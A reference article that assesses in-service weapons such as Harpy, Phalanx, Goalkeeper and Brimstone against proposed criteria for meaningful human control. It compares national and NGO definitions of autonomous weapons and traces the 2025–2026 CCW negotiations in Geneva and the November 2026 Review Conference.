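# Judging Weapons in Service Against Human Control Criteria: Harpy, Phalanx, Brimstone and Others

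## What does it mean to judge a weapon against human control criteria?

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human action. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that bans or restricts certain weapons. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), described an emerging consensus in those talks that autonomy in weapons must be limited and that people must keep responsibility for the use of force. How much human control this requires is still disputed. The British organisation Article 36 established the common phrase "meaningful human control" in the debate and has circulated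 papers on it since 2013. It treats the phrase as a placeholder that states have yet to define. Human control criteria are proposed definitions, which list the conditions that must hold before one can say that people, and not the machine, control a use of force.

Part of the debate concerns weapons that nobody has built yet. The weapons below are already in service.

- Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (an expendable armed aircraft that can wait over an area before it strikes), searches for active radars and attacks one that it finds.
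- Phalanx, an American close-in weapon system (CIWS), is a radar-directed gun that serves warships as a last defence against incoming missiles and aircraft.
- Goalkeeper, a Dutch CIWS, does the same job with a heavier gun.
- Brimstone, a British air-launched missile for use against vehicles, is a fire-and-forget weapon, which means that it can need no human input after launch.
- In the Ukraine war, some small attack drones carry software for automatic terminal guidance, so that the drone steers itself through the last part of the flight.

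Assessing one of these weapons means answering two questions that people often treat as one: whether the weapon is autonomous, and whether its use is under enough human control.

### The steps of an attack

An attack with any of these weapons follows much the same steps. A person or a sensor detects and identifies an object. A person or a computer selects it as the target. The weapon fires, and something guides it to the target. Somebody may still be able to stop the attack up to a certain point. A machine can take over any or all of these steps.

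The debate centres on two of the steps, selecting a target and applying force to it, which diplomats call the critical functions. If a missile only steers itself towards an aircraft that a pilot has chosen, the pilot has still selected the target. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) therefore leaves out weapons that are autonomous only in navigation, or only in locking on to a target defined beforehand.

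In a 2019 discussion paper, Article 36 distinguished sensor-triggered weapons from ordinary guns and bombs. A commander using a gun or bomb applies force to a "where and when", meaning the place and time at which the commander believes the target to be. With a sensor-triggered weapon, the commander applies force to a "what", because the weapon strikes whenever its sensors return a certain pattern. The commander does not know in advance exactly where or when that will happen.

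That pattern is the weapon's target profile. It may consist of a radar signature, a heat shape, a sound or a weight. The profile stands in for the intended target, and the two can differ a good deal. Article 36 uses landmines as an example. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes when something presses on it with more than about 10 kilograms, so either a soldier or a farmer can set it off. An anti-vehicle mine that needs more than 150 kilograms has a narrower profile, since fewer things are that heavy, but either a tank or a tractor can set it off. Much of the argument about weapons in service is about how far the profile and the intended target overlap, and what else is nearby when they do not.

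### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers, officials and journalists usually describe human involvement in terms of a "loop", the cycle of decisions that ends in a strike. A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot select and strike targets unless that person acts. A person on the loop watches a weapon that selects and strikes targets by itself, and can veto or abort a strike. People are out of the loop if nobody has either role once the weapon is active. Boulanin and colleagues treat a weapon with a person properly in the loop as remote-controlled, and therefore not as an AWS.

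The labels are useful but too coarse to settle a case, partly because the answer depends on where one draws the loop. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics and AI, gives the example of AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of airspace, switches on its own radar, detects the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop if it is drawn around the decision to launch, but outside it if it is drawn around the guidance.

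A weapon's label can also change. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes Brian Cox on a system that can perform its functions with a person in, on or out of the loop, as the operator prefers. The label "human-in-the-loop" would describe a setting of that system that the operator may change.

The labels also don't show how good the human involvement is. An operator who presses a button to approve a target proposed by a computer is formally in the loop. But if the approval only rubber-stamps the machine's calculation, Boulanin and colleagues argue, the weapon is in effect an AWS "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. Similarly, an operator who supervises a weapon is on the loop whether they have half a minute to consider a veto or only a second or two, which gives them little chance to use it.

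*What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) uses a finer scale of five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At level 1 a person selects and attacks every target. At level 4 the machine does both while a person supervises and can override it, and at level 5 it acts on goals set at the planning or activation stage with no one involved afterwards. This is an improvement, but a level still describes only the relation between operator and machine, not whether the weapon is over open sea or over a town.

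### Class and control verdict

A weapon's class is the category a definition puts it in, such as autonomous, semi-autonomous or automatic. A control verdict is a judgement on whether the weapon, or one use of it, is under enough human control. Classing a weapon requires knowing which steps the machine performs. Reaching a verdict also requires knowing what the weapon can hit, where and for how long it operates, and who is monitoring it.

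A weapon can be autonomous and still be under enough human control for its job, and Phalanx may be an example. The ICRC lists close-in weapon systems, the class Phalanx belongs to, among weapons already in use that fit its description of an autonomous weapon system or have modes that do. By that description, weapons of this class are autonomous when they fire automatically. Amoroso and Tamburrini want strict limits on autonomy, yet they suggest that supervision with a power of veto might be an acceptable level of control for Phalanx and for two ground-based defences, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, because these weapons defend sites or vehicles with people in them.

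Conversely, a weapon may not count as autonomous and still do badly against human control criteria. If a drone does nothing by itself except lock on to an object its pilot has marked, it falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. But the pilot may not have had a clear enough picture to know what the object was.

Some of the confusion comes from definitions that cover only unacceptable weapons. Article 36 (2016) proposed to reserve the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" for weapons that have elements of autonomy and lack the necessary human control. In that usage, an acceptably controlled autonomous weapon is a contradiction in terms. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) compared this narrow usage with a broad one, in which the term covers all weapons with some autonomy in the critical functions and only some of those weapons are unacceptable. It treats the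 choice between the two as political and notes that the line around the unacceptable weapons might fall in the same place either way. I think that is right about the line, but the narrow usage makes existing weapons harder to discuss, because one has to judge a weapon before naming it. I use the broad sense from here on.

### Five tests

Different bodies have proposed criteria that overlap heavily, and five tests cover most of what they share. The list of five is this reference's own summary, and no treaty or organisation has adopted it.

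| Test | Plain question | What a pass looks like | What a fail looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Did a person pick the target, or at least a narrow kind of target? | A person points out the object, or the profile fits only things like incoming missiles | The profile also fits civilian objects or people |
| Knowledge of the setting | Does the user know what is in the area and what could enter it? | Current information shows that nothing civilian there fits the profile | The user relies on old information or cannot observe the area |
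| Limits of time and area | Is the weapon active only in a place and period that the user can assess? | Minutes over a bounded stretch of empty sea | Hours over a wide area where people come and go |
| Ability to supervise and stop | Can a person follow the attack and call it off in time? | A trained operator sees the engagement develop and has time to veto it | The link is dead, or there is time only to watch |
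| Predictability and responsibility | Can the user foresee the effects, and will an identifiable person answer for them? | Realistic trials support the user's expectation, and a commander owns the decision | Nobody can explain the strike, and each person involved can point to another |

The tests follow Article 36 in posing questions to a reviewer and in requiring that a commander understand the profile and the context and that someone be accountable. They use the SIPRI–ICRC report's division between controls on the weapon's parameters, controls on its environment and controls through human–machine interaction. The limits on targets, duration, area and situation come from the position the ICRC adopted on 12 May 2021, as does the view that states should prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those used against people. Amoroso and Tamburrini add the principle that the control required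 depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works.

The choice of target is easiest to assess when the target is military by nature. A warship or a missile in flight will still be a military objective an hour after the weapon is activated, whereas a house is one only while enemy forces are using it, and no sensor profile captures that. For this reason, the ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, and a narrow target profile is not enough by itself if a target's status can change.

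A commander who knows the setting can make up for some of what a weapon's target profile misses. Suppose a weapon homes on the heat of vehicle engines and the commander means to hit armoured vehicles. On a road that civilians also use, the commander has to know that their cars fit the profile too. The same crude profile does much less harm in an area that the armed force has reliably cleared of civilians. Clearing an area is a form of control, and navies and air forces use it when they declare exclusion zones.

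Time and area matter because the longer a weapon searches and the further it can travel, the more likely it is that something has changed since activation and the user's knowledge is out of date. Article 36 notes that the tests interact, since a weapon with a broad profile may need tighter limits on area and time than one with a narrow profile. It also concedes that its questions mark no clear line between sufficient and insufficient control. The five tests have the same limitation, so they can guide a judgement but not determine it.

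On supervision, Boulanin and colleagues report a good deal of research on how badly people do it. Attention flags over long watches, and operators come to trust the machine too much. A single operator may also be too few. They cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people that robots need:

N<sub>h</sub> = N<sub>v</sub> + N<sub>p</sub> + 1

Here N<sub>h</sub> is the number of people, N<sub>v</sub> the number of vehicles and N<sub>p</sub> the number of payloads on them, and the extra one is a safety officer. One vehicle with one payload therefore needs three people. The formula can't be applied mechanically to a naval gun or a missile, but it suggests that having "a human" at a console proves little about human control.

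Predictability and responsibility belong in one test because a person can hardly be held responsible for effects that nobody could foresee. Simple programming does not guarantee predictability, since even a computer that follows fixed "if this happens, do that" rules will produce different results in different surroundings. Weapons whose software keeps learning after activation are even less predictable, and the ICRC considers that weapons which use such software to select targets would probably be unlawful by nature.

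Assessors disagree about whether a weapon has to pass every test, and above all about live supervision. Amoroso and Tamburrini hold that full autonomy after activation is incompatible with meaningful human control. Boulanin and colleagues allow a narrow exception for weapons used against objects, where supervision might be unnecessary if limits on the weapon and control of its surroundings make the user sufficiently certain that protected people and things are not at risk. Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology goes further and argues that militaries may permissibly deploy weapons that select and engage targets with no human input or oversight at the time. Because his claim is about permissibility, an assessor could accept it and still record that such a weapon fails on supervision. But two assessors who agree on every fact about a weapon can reach opposite verdicts if only one of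 them treats supervision as indispensable.

### Design, mode or use

Assessors can also reach opposite verdicts on the same weapon because they are judging different things. One may be judging its design, another a single mode, and a third how a particular unit used it on a particular day.

Judging a weapon's design means judging what the weapon makes possible, such as whether an operator could call it off through a link or whether the user can restrict the area it searches. Article 36 accepts that a reviewer might find some technologies unable to allow the necessary control whatever the procedures around them, so a weapon can fail on its design alone. A favourable verdict on the design can establish only that adequate control is available, because even a good abort function doesn't help if the crew has left its post.

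International humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war, similarly distinguishes between weapons and attacks. It prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC reads this as requiring that a weapon be capable of lawful use in all normal or expected circumstances. The law separately prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and each attack is judged by what happened in its particular circumstances, so a lawful weapon can be used in an unlawful attack.

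The judgment can depend on which mode a weapon is in. Brimstone can home on a laser spot that a person holds on a chosen vehicle, or it can search a designated area and pick out a vehicle by itself. The two modes give different results on the choice of target, so saying "Brimstone is under human control" is incomplete without naming the mode. The same is true of any weapon with both a manual and an automatic setting.

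To judge a use of a weapon, the assessor needs facts about one attack. Boulanin and colleagues regard this level as decisive because the law requires human judgement in a specific attack, and they hold that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, published at the United States Military Academy, puts more weight on those earlier stages. It describes a strike that kills six noncombatants, after which everyone asks whether the operator had meaningful control, and argues that this is the wrong question because it overlooks the designers and the planner who authorised the weapon for that environment. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Designers and planners do exercise control, and they may deserve the blame when a strike goes wrong, but they cannot know what has just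 driven into the target area.

Judging a use also requires deciding when it begins. Lawyers differ over whether an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when somebody activates it or only when it detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues choose activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger. The ICRC's 2026 paper also puts the start at activation. The choice makes little difference for a gun that fires at a missile seconds after the crew switches it to automatic. For a munition that circles for hours in search of a radar, starting at activation means that whoever launches it has to account for everything that might happen in the meantime, including the enemy parking the radar beside a hospital.

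## Which of these weapons count as autonomous, and according to whom?

Phalanx is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, but only an automated one under the definition Britain's Ministry of Defence used for most of the 2010s. The features of autonomous weapons that China listed in 2018 exclude Phalanx and every other weapon in service. These definitions differ in a few words, such as "select", "intervention" and "understand", and in their purpose. Some drafters wanted to describe existing weapons, and others wanted to single out weapons they feared.

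### The American directive

The United States Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it on 25 January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition expressly includes what are usually called human-supervised weapons, which an operator watches and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is one meant to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

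Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends mostly on the meaning of "select", which the 2012 edition defined as deciding which individual target or specific group of targets to engage. A crew that switches Phalanx to automatic doesn't decide which particular missiles to engage, so the gun is a human-supervised autonomous weapon. The people who launch Harpy choose an area and a kind of radar signal but not a specific radar, so Harpy is autonomous too. A drone that steers itself into a vehicle its pilot has marked is semi-autonomous, because a semi-autonomous weapon may home in on a selected target by itself.

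Brimstone is harder to classify because its class depends partly on what the crew does. The directive counts a fire-and-forget missile as semi-autonomous if its users follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets they selected. If a pilot has located a column of tanks with nothing else nearby, a Brimstone launched at it is semi-autonomous. If the pilot launches it into an area where there might be some tanks, it looks autonomous, though the pilot could still argue that "the tanks in that area" are a specific target group, since the directive sets no maximum size for a group.

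A weapon's class matters inside the Pentagon because senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are human-supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. A weapon like Phalanx can therefore count as autonomous and still not need the review. The requirement about control applies to every class, and says that a weapon must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

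The policy may change soon. In discussing what it means for a weapon to select a target, Sari (2026) still cites the January 2023 edition. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026), it directs the head of the department to issue a policy update. The following month, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the existing definitions instead of starting again.

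*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report on NDTV, describes a revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, approved in April, that looks ahead to systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Under Directive 3000.09, Phalanx autonomously selects and strikes targets in automatic mode, so the official's statement can be true only if the gun's fire-control computer doesn't count as AI.

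### Britain's "higher-level intent"

Britain's Ministry of Defence used a much narrower definition. In a 2011 doctrine note and a 2017 publication on unmanned aircraft, it reserved the word "autonomous" for a system capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". Such a system would work out what its commander wanted, look at its surroundings and choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight. An automated system, by contrast, follows preset rules in response to its sensors, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do.

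The definition requires a weapon to understand a commander's intent, and no gun or missile in service does, so none counts as autonomous. The 2011 note gave Phalanx as an example of a fully automated weapon. Harpy and Brimstone also follow preset rules and would have fallen into the same category. The definition also made it easy for ministers to say, without giving anything up, that Britain had no autonomous weapons and no plans for any.

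In 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI told the government that its definition was out of step with those of most other governments. By 2023 the ministry had no working definition. A second Lords committee then urged it to adopt one, but the government declined. A policy published in 2022 had replaced the definition. It opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". One advantage is that a British official can ask whether people are sufficiently involved in a Brimstone strike without first settling whether Brimstone is autonomous. But outsiders cannot tell which weapons raise that question under the policy.

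### The ICRC, SIPRI and the campaigners

The ICRC's definition covers weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. In practice, that means sensor-triggered weapons, which strike whatever matches their target profile at a time and place the user does not choose. Harpy fits that description closely, as does a close-in gun in automatic mode, though the gun's crew knows the time and place to within seconds and a few kilometres. Brimstone fits when it searches an area for vehicles, but not when someone marks the target with a laser.

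"Intervention" here means intervention after activation, so a weapon that people have programmed with the signals of a certain radar can still count as autonomous. SIPRI used the same approach in its 2020 report with the ICRC. In its own earlier mapping of the field, SIPRI preferred to examine autonomy one function at a time, which avoids putting a single label on a weapon that steers itself but does not choose its target.

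Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* used a narrower category. It called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", which covered weapons with no human in the loop and weapons whose human supervisor has so little scope to act that they are effectively out of the loop. The report placed Phalanx among "automatic weapons defense systems", which it treated as forerunners of the weapons it wanted banned, even though Phalanx's crew has only seconds to act. Human Rights Watch was seeking a pre-emptive ban, which is easier to argue for if it does not remove weapons already on warships.

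The Stop Killer Robots coalition, which Human Rights Watch helped to found, now describes autonomous weapons much more broadly, as systems that detect and apply force to a target based on sensor inputs, without direct human inputs. This description drops the word "select", which avoids the argument over who selects the target, and it clearly covers Harpy and Phalanx. The coalition can use such a broad description because it no longer asks for a ban on every weapon that fits it. It wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and to regulate the others.

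### Governments that drew the line past their own weapons

The Dutch government took its definition from a 2015 report by two of its advisory bodies. The report describes a weapon that selects and engages targets matching predefined criteria, after humans decide to deploy it knowing that people cannot stop the attack once it has started. Because of that last condition, Goalkeeper, the Dutch navy's own gun at the time, does not count as autonomous as long as its crew can order it to cease fire. A missile that searches for its own target and cannot be recalled does count. The Pentagon classes guns like Goalkeeper as autonomous, because under its definition a weapon can be autonomous even if people can override it.

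China's 2018 working paper listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it operates without human control throughout its task, nobody can terminate it, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon with all five would be useless to any army, and none of the weapons in this reference comes close to meeting them all. In 2022 China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and said that people must always be able to suspend the acceptable ones. This brought real weapons back into the discussion, but any ban would still cover only weapons far removed from those in service.

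In 2019, Russia defined autonomous weapons as unmanned technical means "other than ordnance" that carry out missions without any involvement of an operator. Ordnance includes missiles and expendable munitions, so this definition excludes Brimstone and very probably Harpy, regardless of how they find their targets.

France has moved furthest. In 2016 it held that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist and that supervised weapons should not count as such. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript, records that in August 2026 the French ambassador supported a characterisation and wanted it to be broad, technologically neutral and able to evolve.

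### The definitions applied

The table below applies each definition to the same weapons. "Stated" means that the body that issued the definition has itself classified the weapon or its type. "Inferred" means that the classification comes from applying the body's wording to the weapon, and the body might disagree.

| Definition | Harpy | Phalanx or Goalkeeper, firing automatically | Brimstone, searching an area by itself |
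|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous (inferred) | Autonomous, human-supervised (inferred) | Semi-autonomous if the crew selected the group of vehicles, otherwise autonomous (inferred) |
| UK, 2011 to early 2020s | Automated (inferred) | Automated (stated for Phalanx) | Automated (inferred) |
| ICRC | Autonomous (inferred) | Autonomous (stated for close-in weapons as a type) | Autonomous (inferred) |
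| SIPRI, in the 2020 report with the ICRC | Autonomous (inferred) | Autonomous (inferred) | Autonomous (inferred) |
| Human Rights Watch, 2012 | Fully autonomous (inferred) | Automatic, a forerunner (stated for Phalanx) | Fully autonomous, if a missile counts as a robot (inferred) |
| Stop Killer Robots | Autonomous (inferred) | Autonomous (inferred) | Autonomous (inferred) |
| Netherlands, 2015 | Autonomous if nobody can recall it (inferred) | Not autonomous while the crew can stop it (inferred) | Autonomous if nobody can recall it (inferred) |
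| China, 2018 | Not autonomous (inferred) | Not autonomous (inferred) | Not autonomous (inferred) |
| Russia, 2019 | Not autonomous, as ordnance (inferred) | Not autonomous while an operator is involved (inferred) | Not autonomous, as ordnance (inferred) |

Most of the cells are inferences because governments rarely classify named weapons in public. Harpy is autonomous under every definition that does not reserve the word for future machines or exclude munitions. The definitions disagree about the close-in guns because they differ on whether human supervision matters. They disagree about Brimstone because they differ on how specific a human choice must be to count as selecting a target, which also became the main question in Geneva.

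### The text negotiated in Geneva

States that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) discuss autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts. From 2024 to 2026 the Group's task was to draft "elements of an instrument", which might or might not be a treaty. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a rolling text that he revised after each round of comments.

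The text under discussion in September 2025 covered weapons that can select and engage a target without intervention by a human user. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter from the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, one of the most debated issues that week was whether to add the word "identify". Each added verb narrows the class of weapons covered, because a weapon must do everything listed. Someone could argue that a gun that fires at any object with the speed and heading of an attacking missile has detected and selected a target but has not identified it.

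The chair put "identify" back in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December. To limit the effect, he added that a weapon stays in the class even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* noted that he also removed a passage defining "lethal". The December text kept "lethal" in the name of the class but specified that using a weapon only to damage objects does not exclude it from the class. Without that sentence, a state could have claimed that Harpy is not lethal because it attacks radars, or that Phalanx is not lethal because it attacks missiles.

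When the Group met for its last session on 31 August 2026, the characterisation had become paragraph 25 of a draft report. The American delegation asked to add that the weapon engages its target "with lethal force", which would have reopened the argument over lethality. The French ambassador opposed defining lethality, arguing that international humanitarian law contains no such concept. South Africa proposed "positively identify" to add an element of certainty and strengthen accountability. The wording might have weakened accountability instead, because a weapon too crude to identify anything positively would have fallen outside the characterisation.

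The most important addition in that week's draft excludes a system from the characterisation when the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine "the specific target or specific group of targets". A system is still included if they determine only a set of potential targets or the characteristics of such targets. Türkiye called this a carefully negotiated package and insisted on keeping the exclusion in full. Italy endorsed the exclusion because it confines any future instrument to cases in which people do not define the object of the attack.

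Delegates were still arguing about paragraph 25 on 3 September, when the chair, in the United Nations transcript for that day, asked them not to touch it because he was "still doing some thinking". The next day, before the Group adopted its report, he put on record how he understood the paragraph. A transcript published by the United Nations, again automatic and unofficial, gives three points that matter for weapons in service:

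- The words "is capable of" govern the whole characterisation, so what counts is what a system can do.
- The purpose for which somebody designed a system, and its primary function, are irrelevant. The Group had considered proposals framed in those terms and not adopted them.
- A "specific group of targets" is one that the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A category within which the weapon picks its own targets is not a specific group.

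The Group then adopted the report by consensus. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story, put the number of countries at 128. The Group's report does not bind them. Türkiye, for one, stated for the record that it regards the characterisation as only descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings.

### Would the Geneva text cover these weapons?

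On the chair's reading, Phalanx and Goalkeeper count as autonomous. In automatic mode, the crew approves a category, roughly objects that fly at the ship like missiles, and the gun selects objects within it. Purpose is irrelevant on this reading, so it doesn't matter that both guns are defensive. Supervision doesn't exempt them either, because a crew that could have intervened but didn't has not determined a specific target.

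Harpy is covered in its normal use, in which it searches an area for any radar that matches its library of signals. A user might argue that intelligence had located one air-defence battery and that the battery's radars were the specific group. The chair's example of an identified formation partly supports this argument. But if another radar of the same type switches on nearby, Harpy may attack it, and the user's claim to have determined the target then seems weak.

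Brimstone could fall on either side, depending on what the pilot designates. A pilot who has seen a column and sends missiles against it has determined the target, a particular formation, even if each missile selects its own vehicle. If the pilot designates only an area and a kind of vehicle, the missile is selecting a target within a category. The Geneva text therefore draws much the same line as the American directive. One useful difference is that the chair has said what does not count as a group.

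The drones with terminal guidance are the easiest to classify. If the pilot marks a vehicle and the drone only steers itself there, a person has chosen the target. The French ambassador said that weapons with autonomy in only part of the process are excluded and that existing law governs them. A drone that searches for another target after losing the marked vehicle would have to be classified differently.

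Weapons with more than one mode remain difficult to classify. If the test is capability, Brimstone is a lethal autonomous weapon system even when a soldier guides it with a laser, because it could have searched by itself. Yet the exclusion applies "when" people determine the specific target, which describes a particular attack. The chair asked delegations to read the sentences together and consistently, but didn't explain how to do so for a missile with more than one mode. The sensible approach would be to use capability to decide whether the weapon falls within the subject and the particular attack to decide whether the rules apply, but a state could defend either reading.

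### What each side gains

States and organisations that want a wide definition generally do not want to scrap Phalanx. The French ambassador said that the characterisation shows which systems an instrument covers, while other paragraphs decide what to prohibit or restrict. In its August *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC insisted that states must not weaken paragraph 25 or reduce its scope. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, and the same paper lists missiles, tanks, military radars and warships among them. Phalanx, Brimstone and Harpy are built to attack targets on that list, so all three could remain in service under that restriction if they met the ICRC's other conditions.

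A wide definition also lets negotiators learn from practice. Navies have spent decades working out when to switch a gun to automatic and whom to put at the console, and a definition that excludes the gun leaves that experience out. A wide definition is harder to evade, too, because a government cannot exempt a weapon by calling it defensive or automated, or by pointing out that the weapon does not understand anything.

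There is also a serious case for a narrow definition. The more weapons an instrument covers, the fewer military powers will accept it, and rules that the main producers reject protect nobody from those producers' weapons. Ukraine's delegate made a similar point in Geneva, saying that an instrument's effectiveness would depend on states' readiness to accept it, and asked the Group to consider realistic scenarios of use. Türkiye worried about systems that need some autonomy to finish a mission or defend themselves when jamming cuts their communications. A broad definition would also create more work. Under the December 2025 text, states should limit the targets, duration, area and number of engagements, test systems in realistic simulations, and make sure that people can deactivate them in time or that they neutralise themselves. Applying these measures to a gun that has defended ships for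 decades might take money and engineers away from scrutinising newer weapons that need it more.

A narrow definition can also be self-serving. If the class contains only machines that nobody can stop and that kill regardless of target, a government can support a ban without giving up any of its own weapons. A wide definition can be self-serving too. An official who says that autonomous weapons have been in use for decades without disaster is using Phalanx's record over open sea to defend weapons that will operate over towns.

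The dispute is sharpest over whether to exempt existing weapons by name or by type. The December 2025 text left room for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and in August Italy proposed postponing that question to later negotiations. An exemption for defensive weapons would cover Phalanx, but it would also cover a sentry gun that fires at people who approach a fence. An exemption for everything already in service would be worse, because it would depend only on when a weapon was fielded. It would protect both Harpy and Phalanx, although they differ greatly in how long and how far they search, and it would reward any state that fielded a weapon just before the deadline. The exclusion for targets that people have specifically determined has a better basis than either exemption, because it depends on what a person did in the attack.

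### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide on further work. Their chair presented both recommendations to a preparatory committee in September, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the meeting. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, but wanted negotiations to begin on the basis of the agreed text. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate from the earlier draft, 66 of them parties to the Convention. Russia welcomed the report and hoped the conference would endorse it, but said it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that states should choose their own methods of human control.

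The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the parties gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The ICRC regretted that they had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding one, which 163 states had called for in a United Nations General Assembly committee the month before. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) named the United States, Russia and Israel, which makes Harpy, among the states that opposed binding commitments.

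The conference's president expects the new work to help settle which autonomous weapons to ban and which to permit under regulation. To do that, negotiators will have to consider the weapons already in service again. They will decide by consensus, so a state can hold up the instrument to keep its own guns or loitering munitions out of it, and any other state can hold it up to have them included.

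## Who has surveyed weapons in service, and how?

In the first years of the Geneva talks, delegates had little information about weapons already in service. Conn (2016) recalled in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* that in three years of expert meetings, participants typically mentioned only two or three deployed weapons that seemed autonomous, such as Harpy and an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. The ICRC asked for better data. Several researchers have since compiled surveys from public sources. Most recorded what the weapons can do, fewer examined what people still do, and hardly any judged whether the weapons meet human control criteria.

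### What the machines can do by themselves

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a one-year SIPRI study, is the largest survey. It was meant to show diplomats how much autonomy military equipment already had and what was driving or hindering its development. By April 2017 the dataset held 381 systems from twelve countries, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Britain. A system qualified if it could perform at least one function by itself in any of five areas: moving, targeting, handling intelligence, working with other machines or troops, and managing its own condition.

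Only some of the 381 systems were autonomous weapons in service. Of the total, 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed, and the status of the other 11 was unclear. Manufacturers had finished developing 225 systems, while 131 were still in development. Mobility was the most common autonomous function, found in 277 systems, but it often meant only following a series of coordinates that an operator had entered.

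Targeting came second, with 154 systems. Boulanin and Verbruggen divided these by what the machine does with a target once it has found one:

- 50 systems help an operator to find, track or rank targets, and the operator decides whether to attack.
- 49 systems can attack without a person's direct involvement.
- 31 systems help an operator in the same way, but it was unclear whether they could also attack by themselves. Most of these are air defences.
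- 24 systems are unarmed, or in one case possibly unarmed, and pass what they find to other weapons or to a headquarters.

The 49 systems that can attack by themselves make up about 13 per cent of the dataset. In a footnote to this figure, Boulanin and Verbruggen say they could not determine from open sources whether the target recognition in "these" systems was connected to automatic fire control. Without that connection, a weapon cannot attack until an operator approves. The caveat would make more sense for the 31 unclear systems, so the footnote may be misplaced. As printed, it makes 49 an estimate, and conclusions that depend on the exact number would be unreliable.

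The mapping describes five families of weapons that people sometimes call autonomous or semi-autonomous:

- Air defence systems, which include close-in guns like Phalanx and longer-range missile batteries like the American Patriot.
- Active protection systems, which sit on a vehicle and shoot at incoming rockets and missiles.
- Robotic sentry weapons, which are guns that guard a perimeter or a border.
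- Guided munitions, for which the authors chose Brimstone as their illustration.
- Loitering weapons, such as Harpy.

Boulanin and Verbruggen left guided munitions out of their dataset because mapping them properly would have been a study in itself. Their report has a section on these weapons, but it covers only a sample that they call non-representative. The 49 systems in the dataset therefore include no missiles like Brimstone. This omission affects one of the survey's best-known findings, that loitering weapons are the only "offensive" type of weapon system known to find and attack targets autonomously. A Brimstone that searches an area for vehicles is also offensive, so the finding holds only if one treats a missile as ammunition for a weapon system rather than a weapon system itself.

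Most of the other systems that can attack by themselves defend ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. Their crews generally supervise them and use the autonomous mode only when an attack leaves too little time for a person to respond. People set the loitering time, area and target category of loitering weapons in advance.

The most useful part of the survey for the five tests is its explanation of how these weapons recognise targets. Automatic target recognition dates from the 1970s and still works by comparing a sensor reading with a library of stored signatures. The software generally uses simple criteria, often recognising a tank by its shape and height, a missile by its speed or radio emissions, and a submarine by its sound. It works well against an uncluttered background in good weather, but false detections rise sharply if the background is cluttered or the weather is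 bad. It cannot detect whether civilians are near the target. Sentry guns were the only weapons in the survey that used such software to detect people, and they could not distinguish a soldier from a civilian, though one retired model, Samsung's SGR-A1, could recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender.

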